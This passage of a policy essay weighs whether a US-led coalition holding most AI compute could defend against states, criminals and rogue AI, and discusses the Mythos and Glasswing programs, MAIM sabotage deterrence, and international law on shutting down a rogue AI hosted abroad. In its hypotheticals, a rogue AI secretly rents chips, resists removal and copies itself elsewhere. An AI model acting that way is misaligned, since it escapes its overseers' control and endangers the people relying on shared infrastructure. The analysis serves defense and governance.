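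Defending against a large rival therefore takes much more compute, but this doesn't refute the argument. Against the criminal group, the United States could defend itself at any *k* up to 7,200 if it used all its chips, so Barak could be badly wrong about the offense-defense balance and still be right about the outcome. Against a rival attacking with 1 unit, the margin for error is a hundred times smaller.

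### Closer to North Korea or to Russia?

Barak accepted a limit of this kind in his replies to readers of *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. He wrote that people should be able to keep unaligned superintelligences at bay if aligned ones dominate them completely. He compared this dominance to the nuclear balance between the United States and North Korea, not the one between the United States and Russia. In another reply, he imagined 50 biologists trying to do as much damage as possible and 5,000 trying to foresee and prevent it. One reader doubted that even that many defenders would be enough against the worst engineered germs.

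The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, which falls between Barak's two cases. The nuclear balance is similar, with several thousand American warheads against several hundred Chinese ones, and American presidents have still feared China's arsenal. Defenders can survive some successful attacks because a unit of compute is much less destructive than a warhead, but a sevenfold advantage is far from complete dominance.

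The ratio could also shrink. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Barak points out that China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and that the gap is widening. He thinks export controls can gain some time, but that the United States and its allies mainly need to build more compute and power plants of their own.

The same essay makes it clearer whom he considers friendly. He writes that the United States and its democratic allies should keep "their qualitative edge," because a world dominated by China under its current regime "would not be a free one." He treats this danger as separate from terrorists and other misusers of AI, so he has two reasons for wanting democracies to hold most of the compute. His compute-majority argument, that good actors' compute should dominate, is only about attacks by "bad actors," and he does not claim that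 a majority would stop an attack by China.

### What a state has besides chips

A state's share of compute leaves out much of what makes it dangerous. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, describes states as having large hacking teams and networks of machines for launching attacks they can deny. Some governments also stockpile software flaws that nobody else knows about. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, used four such flaws in Windows. These stockpiles take years to build, so a state's current share of compute doesn't reflect them. They can lose their value quickly, though. Project Glasswing has probably ruined part of every major government's stockpile, including that of the United States.

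A state also has territory that foreign defenders cannot enter. In his July essay, Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who considers using an American AI model for an attack. The officer would lose nothing if the model refused, but if the provider detected him, it could expose his whole operation. A Chinese officer can avoid that risk by running a Chinese model on chips in China. American companies could detect him only if he rented their chips or his attack reached a network they were watching.

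The rival's compute also does a lot of useful work. In the illustration, China uses 1 unit to attack and the other 9 to run businesses and protect Chinese hospitals and banks from the same criminals who threaten American ones. Those 9 units are neutral or defensive by Barak's January definitions. If American defenders disabled a Chinese data center to stop an attack, they might also shut down the software guarding a hospital in Chengdu. Each side in a conflict between two blocs therefore risks destroying some of the world's defense against other attackers.

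Until now, the need for skilled labor has limited the cyberattacks of even the strongest states. Cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, though many experts had expected them to be decisive. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes this partly to the months of planning and thousands of hours of work that a sophisticated attack requires. AI that carried out whole attacks on its own would remove that limit. A state's share of compute would then matter more than it does today, so Barak's way of counting may become more accurate as AI improves.

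### Does more searching on both sides help the defender?

The arithmetic above treats *k* as fixed. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) explains why it may not be. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, it doesn't follow that $6 million will overcome $2 million. For example, a wall along half of a border is nearly useless, because invaders can go around it. Doubling the spending completes the wall and makes it far more than twice as effective.

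Their model of hacking concerns zero-days, which are flaws that attackers know about and the software's makers and users do not. Let *N* be the number of flaws in a system, and let *A* and *D* be the attackers' and defenders' effort, measured so that one unit finds one flaw on average. Each side finds flaws at random, and the defenders fix every flaw they find. The attackers can then expect this many zero-days:

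min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first part is the number of flaws the attackers find, and the rest is the fraction of all flaws that the defenders have missed. In a system with 100 flaws, if both sides spend 10 units, the attackers end up with 9 zero-days. At 50 units each they have 25, at 90 they have 9, and at 100 they have none. More effort on both sides helps the attackers at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later it helps the defenders, because they also find most of the flaws the attackers find.

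Outspending the attackers makes this hump much lower. If the defenders always spend nine times as much, the attackers can never expect to find more than about 3 zero-days. Stuxnet used four, but real systems can have far more than 100 flaws, so a patient state would still have some zero-days to use even if it were outspent 9 to 1.

The ratio the defenders need also falls as the attack grows. To keep the attackers below one expected zero-day, the defenders need 25 times the attackers' effort when the attackers put in 2 units, 9 times when they put in 10, and about twice when they put in 50. This helps anyone facing a great power, since even a great power can't find more flaws than exist. The coalition could succeed without dominating China if it found nearly all the flaws first. Barak emphasizes relative power, but finding nearly all the flaws takes a large absolute amount of searching, which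 a majority of the world's compute would certainly help provide.

Nobody knows how many flaws there are, so it is hard to say whether more searching by both sides would now help attackers or defenders. Some of the flaws that Mythos found were old, which suggests that earlier searches were far from complete. If so, more searching could help attackers before it helps defenders.

The model is also a simplification. It leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding, which help attackers. If AI tools tend to find the same flaws whoever uses them, defenders benefit, because they will fix many of the flaws the attackers were counting on. The model's most doubtful assumption is that defenders fix every flaw they find, which Glasswing's members could not do.

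*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats the search for flaws as a race in which the defender first decides how much to invest and the attacker then chooses how hard to look. Each side's time to discovery is random, with an average that falls as its effort rises. If the defenders' discovery rate is *m* and the attacker's is *q*, the attacker finds a given flaw first with probability *q* / (*q* + *m*). If discovery rates are proportional to compute, a rival facing defenders with 0.9 times its compute wins 53 percent of the races. Against defenders with 90 times its compute, it wins 1 in 91, but among the 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing's first partners had found by June, that would still be about 110. The defenders in the model can also invest in repair after a break-in, which matters because they can tolerate losing some races if they remove intruders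 quickly.

Recent studies disagree about which side AI will help more. CNAS warns that the best AI is becoming expensive to run. A defender may be unable to afford it for every system, while an attacker needs it only for the systems it chooses to attack. If defending each of 100 hospitals takes as much compute as attacking one of them, then *k* is 100 even if the technology itself favors neither side. Fixing software that all the hospitals use would sharply reduce *k*.

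*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) argues that AI lets attackers use compute to do more of the work that once required scarce experts, such as finding flaws and moving through a network. Defenders still have to make safe changes to systems that may need to keep running. Each organization also has an incentive to spend too much on being harder to attack than its neighbors and too little on comparing warning signs with them, which would help everyone. This finding supports a coalition that pools information more than chips.

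Barak expects cybersecurity to favor defenders eventually. Cheap AI programmers would let companies fix bugs without giving up new features, and AI agents could give a small hospital the round-the-clock security staff it cannot afford today. AI might eventually prove mathematically that important programs work as they should. He accepts that attackers may gain more in the short run because they may adopt AI sooner. One reason defenders could be slower, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is that critical industries need reliable tools but have no standard way to check the quality of AI security tools, whereas attackers can use whatever works.

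Lohn collected nine arguments that hacking favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and found no single answer to how AI will change the balance. Two of the best-known arguments can both be true of the same network, even though they sound like opposites: attackers need to succeed only once, and attackers have to get through every layer of defense.

The case for defense is stronger in the long run than in the next few years. That difference matters more against a state than against criminals, who attack whenever there is money in it. A state can wait until its rivals have found many flaws but fixed few of them.

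### How the majority looks from Beijing

The compute majority that makes Americans safer also gives China good reason to feel unsafe, as officials in Beijing can see by doing the same arithmetic with the sides reversed. If the United States put 10 percent of its 72 units into an attack, it would be using 7.2 units. China could defend itself with at most 10, an advantage of 1.4 to 1, and only by stopping everything else it does with AI. At 14 percent, the United States would be attacking with more compute than China has.

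This is a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less safe, and the other state responds in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, because states then have more to fear from one another and more reason to attack first. It is also worse when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

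Hacking makes offense and defense especially hard to tell apart. In his 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Ben Buchanan argued that states break into one another's networks partly for defense, to learn what attacks to expect. The state that discovers the intruder cannot know whether it was only looking or preparing an attack. Lohn also counts breaking into rivals' networks as a way governments defend their countries, since it lets them warn of attacks and sometimes disrupt them.

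AI tools that find software flaws create the same problem before anyone breaks in, because a spy agency can exploit the same flaws that a software company would fix. An inspector can tell a bomb shelter from a bomber, but the chips and the model look the same whether they are used for defense or attack. US promises would not settle the matter either, because Chinese officials cannot check what the US government does with its early access to Anthropic's models.

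Improving defense only partway may not make two rivals safer. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less destructive. They do worst in between, where they have to arm heavily to deter each other and any war that breaks out is large. The model covers war in general, so it is only weak evidence about hacking.

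### Chinese reactions to Mythos

Chinese reactions to Mythos fit the security dilemma closely. On June 24, 2026, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" at a conference in Beijing. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou thought the Americans were astute to create Glasswing, but complained that they could use Mythos to scan China's systems while China could not even see the model. He wanted a Chinese equivalent as a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability," much as nuclear powers deter one another.

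Zhou also presented two products that he said filled the gap. One, which he called "China's version of Mythos," finds flaws, and the other automates defense. According to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he described AI that finds flaws as a national asset, useful both for protecting infrastructure and for gaining an offensive advantage. The speech illustrates the dilemma clearly, because an American official who read it would conclude that China's defensive tool was also a weapon.

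It is unclear how good 360's tool is. The company said it had found 3,432 flaws, but Chinese authorities had confirmed only 105. Zhou admitted that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 percent behind in basic ability, but said 360 made up the difference by combining models with security experts' knowledge, databases of known flaws and automated tools. That approach is reasonable, and it would make compute a poorer measure of a country's hacking strength, because good tools can partly replace a better model. But Zhou sells cybersecurity to companies and government agencies, so he profits from alarm about Mythos. He also belongs to China's top political advisory body, so his words carry some official weight, though they are not government policy.

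China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC had already made the complaint about Glasswing in April, when they wrote that the program completely excluded Chinese companies, as ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reported in translation. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. The analysts argued that without access to the findings, Chinese companies would have to search for the flaws themselves and would stay exposed for longer. They may have overstated this, since published fixes protect Chinese users too, but an attacker could exploit a flaw before its fix comes out.

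Other Chinese commentators were more sympathetic. An essay on the technology site GeekPark defended Anthropic's decision not to release the model. A Chinese security researcher, speaking anonymously, thought it made sense to let large companies check their own systems first. An article for startup founders was more cynical and described a hypothetical in which Anthropic charged "protection money" to companies that shared its values. The article was about business and did not mention China, but a foreign government could have the same worry about depending on a single supplier of defense.

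By late summer the worry had reached the Chinese government. Officials feared that the United States could use Mythos as an offensive weapon and resented being denied it even for ordinary purposes, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. In case Washington acted first, they were preparing possible countermeasures, such as sanctions or placing American AI companies on a restricted list. These would have had little effect on Anthropic, which does no business in China. The officials still wanted a friendly mood for Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September, so they had not given up on talks.

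This doesn't prove that Beijing would have been less suspicious if Anthropic had admitted a few Chinese companies, since the American and Chinese governments had been accusing each other of hacking critical infrastructure for years. But Chinese observers did treat a program for fixing software as a shift in military power, and at least one Chinese company, 360, responded with its own tool. 360's search for flaws could still help everyone if it reports what it finds to the software's makers. If it gives the flaws to Chinese intelligence instead, Glasswing will have helped create the kind of attacker it was meant to guard against.

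### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect great powers to restrain one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out, and Schmidt also worked on the plan for an inner circle and a suppliers' group.

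Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing to build superintelligence endangers everybody if it loses control of the AI. If it keeps control, it might develop weapons that leave its rivals helpless, such as a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure all at once, a way to find nuclear submarines in the ocean, or a missile shield that blocks retaliation. Rivals have reason to fear both outcomes, and therefore to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every state expects this, none will dare to try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers.

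Sabotage could range from hacking that quietly spoils a training run to missiles fired at data centers. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered similar action to cripple China's nuclear program. To keep such threats from starting a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell one another clearly which actions would bring which response, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

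MAIM is a problem for the compute-majority argument because a state doesn't need much compute to threaten a data center. Building a majority takes years and hundreds of billions of dollars, but a few missiles or one well-placed piece of malware could disable much of it. China could therefore deter the United States with a tenth of the compute, or with no AI at all. Putting more of a coalition's chips in a few huge buildings also makes those buildings better targets.

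Sabotage could also damage the common defense. The data centers that train a new model may also run the AI that scans software for flaws and watches networks for rogue AI. A strike meant to stop an American bid for dominance could disable those defenses too, which would benefit criminals everywhere. A coalition that expected such strikes would have to keep part of its defensive compute elsewhere.

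Critics of MAIM doubt that rivals would believe the threats. A government can show off a missile, but it can't easily prove that it has hidden access to a rival's data center, because the rival would then find and close it. States would be left with the threat of physical attack, which is believable only if they would risk a war over a training run. Good cybersecurity also weakens the threat of sabotage, because each fix by Glasswing's members makes it harder for China to sabotage a model quietly, as well as for criminals to steal one.

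Timing is another problem. Nuclear deterrence works because a country can retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a country has to act before its rival succeeds, so it needs to know how close the rival is and at what point to act. Nobody has agreed on that threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that defining thresholds, signaling intentions and monitoring rival projects are problems without neat technical solutions. A government that mistook an ordinary project for a bid for dominance might attack needlessly, and one that feared being too late would be tempted to attack early.

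Barak's July essay describes such a scenario. After a serious AI incident, the American government restricts the best models to the labs and to national security, and rumors spread about what the models can do. China stops releasing open models and begins a secret program. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first. Barak also worries that countries with nuclear weapons might use them before new defenses make them useless, which implies that a defense that works too well against another great power could be dangerous.

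MAIM is more convincing as a description of what rivals might do than as a plan for keeping the peace. If holding most AI compute began to look like a route to complete dominance, other nuclear powers would probably act against the coalition. The coalition would need to show that it was using its compute for something less threatening, which is hard when the same models can both fix software and attack it.

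### What restrains a state

Ordinary deterrence may matter more than compute. A state has cities, an economy and leaders who want to stay in power, so its enemies can threaten to retaliate if it attacks. The United States and China have spied on each other's computers for years, but neither is known to have used hacking to shut down the other's power grid or hospitals, though both have the chips to try. Fear of retaliation is a good explanation for their restraint, but large attacks have also been difficult and unreliable, and the two countries' economies depend on each other. If AI makes such attacks easy, it will become clearer how much of the restraint was due to fear.

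Deterrence works best against the most damaging attacks. A government that blacked out a rival's cities would expect the victim to find out who did it and respond, perhaps with bombs. It has less to fear if it steals data or hides malicious software for later use, since the victim may never be sure who was responsible and would be unlikely to start a war over it. A majority of compute is useful against these smaller attacks because it helps the defenders find flaws and intruders whether or not they can identify the attacker.

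North Korea is a better example of this division than of Barak's original point. A mixture of dominance and deterrence contains it. The United States and its allies outmatch the country in almost every way, and it has not used a nuclear weapon against them. But their dominance hasn't stopped North Korean hackers from robbing banks or made the government give up its bombs, which deter others from invading.

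States also complicate the comparison with a criminal group, which the friends outmatched by 90 to 1. Lohn notes that many of the most disruptive criminal hackers live in countries that protect them from their foreign victims. Some take direction from the government, and some are state hackers earning extra money on the side. The American police can't arrest them, and the host government can deny any connection. If that government also lent 1 unit of compute to a gang that had 0.01, the gang could attack with about a hundred times as much compute as before, and its victims might not know whom to threaten in return.

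## Do outsiders have reason to accept such a coalition?

Most countries outside a defensive coalition would be like Kenya and Brazil, which own few AI chips, run much the same software as everyone else and had no part in deciding who defends it. They would be neither rivals nor havens for criminals, but the coalition would still need their cooperation, because an attacker can rent servers in any of them.

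### What would give a coalition the right?

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule, including the right to make rules and use penalties or rewards to get people to follow them. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people widely believe it has that right. An institution can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. For example, governments might all trust a coalition that secretly passes software flaws to its members' spies, or distrust one that behaves impeccably simply because it is American.

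Legitimacy matters even if outsiders benefit from the coalition's work. Buchanan and Keohane argue that interests change with circumstances, so support that also rests on moral reasons is likely to last longer. Legitimacy also gives people a reason to go along with a decision before they have judged it on its merits, which matters in an emergency. If someone who runs a data center in Nairobi gets a call at night asking her to disconnect a paying customer, she can't check the evidence first, so she has to decide whether the caller is entitled to ask.

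Their standard for institutions such as the World Trade Organization has five main parts:

- **Consent.** Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights should consent, and keep consenting. Buchanan and Keohane don't require every state to agree, because that would give tyrannies a veto.
- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution must not persist in violating basic human rights.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide something people could not otherwise get, and its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do much better.
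- **Integrity.** Its conduct must roughly match its stated goals and procedures.
- **Accountability.** People must be able to find out what it does, impose costs on it when it fails, and challenge the rules about whom it answers to.

An institution can fall short on one of these and still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough.

A more demanding idea in political theory, often called the all-affected principle, is that everyone whose interests a decision seriously affects should have a say in it. For a decision about flaws in Linux, that would be nearly everyone alive. Buchanan and Keohane do not go that far, since no worldwide political structure exists in which everyone could take part. But they share the principle's underlying concern that democratic governments, which answer to their own citizens, tend to neglect foreigners. Requiring only democracies to consent may therefore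 serve rich countries at the expense of the world's poorest people. This is a problem for a coalition of democracies like the one Amodei proposes, because every member could consent to a decision that affects many people living elsewhere.

### Protecting its own networks

A coalition that only guards its own computers makes no rules for outsiders, so it hardly needs a right to rule them, just as a bank doesn't need its neighbors' approval to install locks. Its members still have to respect the rights of the people whose traffic they monitor, and they answer to their own voters and customers for that.

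Defense can hurt bystanders. If hackers route an attack through computers in Lagos, the quickest protection may be to block traffic from Nigeria, and then Nigerian shops would lose foreign customers. The coalition would owe those shops an explanation and a quick way to get innocent addresses unblocked, but not a vote on how it protects itself.

### Withholding tools and knowledge of flaws

Refusing to share is harder to justify, although outsiders have no general right to whatever a coalition owns. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping," which means assuming that an institution must provide something just because it can and nobody else does. For example, Anthropic may be able to scan a Nairobi hospital's software, but that alone does not oblige it to.

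But the hospital has a better claim than that. AI companies help create the danger by building models that can exploit flaws as well as find them, and the hospital uses software with those same flaws. If a surveyor finds a crack in an apartment building and tells only half the tenants, that is worse than declining to inspect the building next door, and the hospital is in the position of a tenant who wasn't told.

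Outsiders may be safer with the coalition than without it, provided they install its fixes promptly. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 5 percent chance each month of finding a flaw in a program that everyone uses. If nobody else looks for the flaw, there is a 71 percent chance that attackers will find it within two years. If coalition members find it immediately and release a fix after three months, the chance that attackers find it before the fix is released is only 14 percent. Three months is a realistic wait, since Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days before publishing a flaw.

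However, comparative benefit requires the coalition to do more than leave outsiders better off than if it did nothing. If the coalition could release the fix after one month, the attackers' chance would fall to 5 percent. Publishing a fix also exposes outsiders who are slow to install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. A hospital that takes six months to update is in the most danger during the six months after the fix is published.

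Telling everybody about an unfixed flaw at once would make a leak too likely. If a coalition told 200 organizations, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the flaw in a month, the chance of a leak that month would be 18 percent, which is worse than the three-month wait. This is a good reason to tell the software's maker and hardly anyone else. But it applies to members as much as to outsiders, so it does not justify letting 200 members protect themselves first.

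The US government has experienced such a delay itself. In June 2017, researchers told Intel about flaws in its processors, now known as Meltdown and Spectre. Before the public learned of them in January 2018, Intel warned some large customers, reportedly including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, but not the US government's cybersecurity officials. Members of Congress then wrote to the companies involved, asking who had decided on the secrecy and whether they had considered its effects on everyone else. A country outside a coalition, such as Kenya, could ask the coalition the same questions.

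Withholding the model itself raises more problems of consent and accountability. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a weak democracy hardly joins the World Trade Organization voluntarily, because staying out would cost it so much. A government that accepts Washington's conditions because it has no other way to protect its banks is in a similar position. They also note that the World Bank has long been accountable, but mostly to its biggest donors. Similarly, in June 2026 Anthropic was accountable to the Commerce Department, but its foreign partners had nowhere to appeal.

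Secrecy about membership gives outsiders less reason to accept the coalition. Buchanan and Keohane compare outsiders to a used-car buyer who reasonably assumes the worst when the seller won't let a mechanic examine the car. A coalition has to hide unfixed flaws, but it rarely has to hide how many applicants it rejected or why. Rejecting an applicant can be legitimate when evidence shows it would misuse the model. Rejecting a hospital because of its country's alliances is much harder to defend, especially if the coalition says its purpose is to protect everyone.

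### The law on entering foreign networks

Acting inside a non-member's computers needs the strongest justification, because normally only the local government may do that. Withholding a fix leaves outsiders no worse protected than before, at least until attackers learn of the flaw, but a member that breaks into a foreign data center might shut down a payment system by mistake, and the people who depend on it never agreed to that risk.

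Governments broadly agree that international law applies to hacking and that one state may not coerce another in matters that are the other's to decide. They disagree about intrusions that involve no coercion and cause no damage. The African Union (2024), in a common position adopted by its Peace and Security Council, declared it unlawful for a state to access computer systems on another state's territory without authorization, even if the access does no harm. It also denied that a state may enforce the law on foreign territory in response to attacks from there. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) contrasts this "pure" sovereignty with a "relative" version, in which an intrusion violates sovereignty only if it causes enough harm.

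The relative version is associated with the Tallinn Manual, a study of the law by an international group of experts. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024), one of several legal commentaries to welcome the African Union's position, argues that it has become very difficult to defend the view that harmless spying is lawful now that an organization of 55 states has rejected it.

Britain is the clearest dissenter. Since 2018 its government has held that international law has no rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace beyond the ban on coercive intervention. In 2020 the US Defense Department's chief lawyer expressed a similar view. Germany accepts such a rule but exempts minor effects, while France and Brazil are closer to the African Union. The split therefore does not follow alliances, and British officials could think it lawful to look inside a server in Marseille even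 if French officials called it a breach of sovereignty.

The African Union says it is strict because states differ so much in what they can do that a right to enter foreign networks would in practice belong to a few powerful countries, which could abuse it. It takes this reasoning from the International Court of Justice's ruling in the Corfu Channel case, whose facts closely resemble those of a rogue AI. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines off Albania and 44 sailors died. Three weeks later, the Royal Navy swept the mines from Albanian waters without permission. The court held Albania responsible for the deaths because Albania must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. But it also held that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, even though the mines endangered anyone who sailed there.

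### A rogue AI in a country that has not joined

Suppose an American company discovers that a rogue AI is renting 500 chips in a commercial data center in Ghana, which has not joined the coalition. The data center also handles mobile payments for thousands of shops.

The simplest response is to call the Ghanaian authorities, who can get a warrant or order the owner to disconnect the chips. In the African Union's view, a state that knows, or should know, that someone is using its territory for unlawful acts against other states must do what it feasibly can to stop them. Ghana might reasonably have known nothing before the call, but once told, it has a duty to act within the limits of its money and expertise. If it lacks the engineers, it can invite foreign ones, and its consent makes their work lawful.

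If nobody answers, or Ghana refuses, American officials who break in and shut down the AI violate the African Union's rule, even if every payment goes through. Under the British view, they might not be in violation as long as they coerce nobody. They could also plead necessity, which excuses a state for breaking an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and does not seriously damage another state's essential interests. Stopping a rogue AI that is about to attack power grids could meet that test. But officials could hardly claim that breaking in was the only way if they had not tried to call Ghana first.

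Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that respond to another state's violation. They fit less well here because Ghana has violated nothing, unless it ignored a warning it could have acted on. The African Union expressly reserved its position on the legality of countermeasures and the limits of necessity, so it has not ruled out all emergency action.

The company might also act alone. The African Union counts only acts attributable to a state as violations of sovereignty, so engineers who broke in without government direction would be breaking Ghanaian criminal law instead. If the US government had directed them, the United States could be responsible as well. A coalition of companies therefore can't avoid the legal problem by leaving governments out, though doing so can change who goes to court.

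French police did something similar in 2019 with little controversy. They took over a server near Paris that controlled a computer worm called Retadup, and used it to make the worm delete itself from about 850,000 infected machines, most of them in Latin America. The machines' owners presumably wanted the worm gone, and the police never had to leave France. The operation might still violate the African Union's rule, read strictly. A rogue AI would be harder to remove, because it might have no central server to seize and could resist or copy itself elsewhere.

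The main difficulty is time. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office, and an AI that can copy itself will act faster than that. The coalition can call first only if it already knows whom to call and that person already has the authority to order a shutdown.

### What outsiders have said

Middle powers have economic or diplomatic weight but no frontier AI industry comparable to that of the United States or China. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) gives them two options. They can align with either country, offering data, energy or favorable treatment in return for access. Or they can coordinate with one another by strengthening an existing network for sharing information about AI risks, bargaining collectively with AI companies, and opening emergency channels through countries such as Switzerland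 and Singapore. Chatham House sees merit in alignment because the next leap in hacking ability will probably come from an American or Chinese company. But it warned on June 3, 2026, that alignment would not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis, and nine days later Washington cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Coordination also has a weakness, because countries without a leading model can share warnings but must still get the model from someone else. They have some bargaining power because AI companies want customers who trust them, and a major cyberattack would disrupt the companies' business along with everyone else's.

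After the June order, some allies began to look like outsiders. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes a West divided into layers, in which one ally gets broad access to American models, another gets limited access, and a third may get none.

India tried to negotiate access to Glasswing. No Indian bank, government agency or technology company had access when Anthropic announced the project, ThePrint reported. The finance minister called in the heads of the banks, and the government raised access for Indian companies in talks with the US administration, according to Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns*. Officials evidently expected Washington to have a say in whom Anthropic, a private company, admitted. They also wanted Claude models for sensitive sectors to run on computers in India, because foreign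 hosting would subject banks and telecom networks to another country's jurisdiction, Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* reported.

Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reported in May that Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were testing their software for flaws that Mythos might exploit. Infosys wanted to fix Finacle, its widely used banking software. ThePrint reported that the companies were patching with Claude Opus 4.7 because they had no access to Mythos. In June, fewer than ten Indian organizations got access, and India's major IT services companies were not among them, according to MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026). If banks depend on Finacle as widely as the reports suggest, Infosys seems to be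 the kind of software maker Glasswing was meant to include.

In principle, many of these governments want the United Nations in charge. In July 2025, BRICS, a group of 11 emerging economies that includes Brazil, India, China and Russia, called for global AI governance "with the United Nations at its core," as MLex's *BRICS leaders call for global efforts for AI governance at Rio summit* (2025) reported. Its leaders also declared that every country, whatever its stage of development, has the right to develop, use and benefit from AI, according to D'Auria. Brazil went further at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and argued that only the UN could provide inclusive governance of AI, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary*.

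The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres warned of an experiment on the world's societies "without a plan, and without consent," according to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026). The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the first day, records Kenya's representative as fearing that poorer countries would remain consumers of technology they had not shaped, "while bearing risks and harms they did not create." This objection is close to the all-affected principle. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large group of developing countries, argued that AI governance would fail if only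 technologically powerful countries shaped it. Algeria called the UN the most legitimate platform.

The speakers in the second day's transcript, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, disagreed widely. The American representative argued that only voluntary cooperation between government and industry was agile enough to keep AI secure. Uganda's minister pointed out that Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's AI compute. Malawi's minister said that countries like his had to accept unacceptable risks or be left behind, and the speaker for the Maldives asked the countries at the frontier to build AI "as a bridge, not as a wall."

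Most speakers in Geneva asked for chips, money, training and a part in writing the rules. Few discussed software flaws or escaped AI, though Lebanon's minister said no country could fight "AI models gone wild" alone, and Cambodia's wanted countries to share information about incidents. The speeches are therefore better evidence that outsiders want a voice than that they would reject a defensive coalition. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs agreed that no single government, company or institution could govern AI alone, but described the UN only as "a distinctive convening platform."

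Governments also don't always act as they speak. India and the United Arab Emirates belong both to BRICS, which wants the UN at the center of AI governance, and to the American-led Pax Silica. They seem to object less to selective coalitions than to being left out of them. Malawi and the Maldives have much less to offer such a coalition, so appealing to principle may be their only way to join.

### Acting first and asking later

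The first argument for acting without wide consent is speed. If Glasswing's first members had waited for 163 delegations to agree, the flaws in everyone's software would have gone unfixed while attackers caught up. The UN's next AI dialogue is not due until May 2027. Outsiders benefit from the fixes even if no one consulted them.

Philosophers have some sympathy for this argument. Lefkowitz (2016) argues in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are undemocratic and did not arise from a free and fair agreement. Buchanan and Keohane add that weak states usually have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than from powerful states dominating those institutions. A flawed coalition with rules may be better for Kenya than an American government that is not bound by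 any.

But urgency justifies less as time goes on. It can explain why Anthropic chose its first 50 partners without consulting Nairobi, but not why, six months later, a foreign power company seeking the highest level of access had to pass a review involving the US government and no other government. The powerful also tend to decide what counts as urgent. And something that benefits everyone may still carry risks for people who had no say in it, such as the shopkeepers in Ghana.

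The Proliferation Security Initiative is the closest precedent for a coalition that acted before it had wide support. In December 2002, Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen, but had to release it because nobody had clear legal authority to seize the cargo. The following May, President George W. Bush announced the initiative to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that deliver them. The United States and ten allies wrote its principles without a treaty or a UN mandate. More than 100 states have since endorsed them.

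One reason for this growth is that the founders claimed no new right to board foreign ships. Participants use the powers they already have in their own ports and waters and over ships flying their flags. For other ships, the United States sought permission in advance by signing agreements with countries such as Liberia and Panama, which register a large share of the world's merchant ships. Under Liberia's agreement, American officials may board a suspect ship if Liberia does not respond within two hours of acknowledging their request.

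Something similar could work for data centers. Ghana could agree in advance that if it did not respond to a properly documented warning within, say, 30 minutes, the owner would disconnect the named chips. Engineers abroad would then not have to break in, and Ghana's parliament could debate the terms before any emergency. Buchanan and Keohane's doubt about voluntary consent still applies, since a state as small as Liberia may have felt it could hardly refuse Washington, but advance permission is much better than none.

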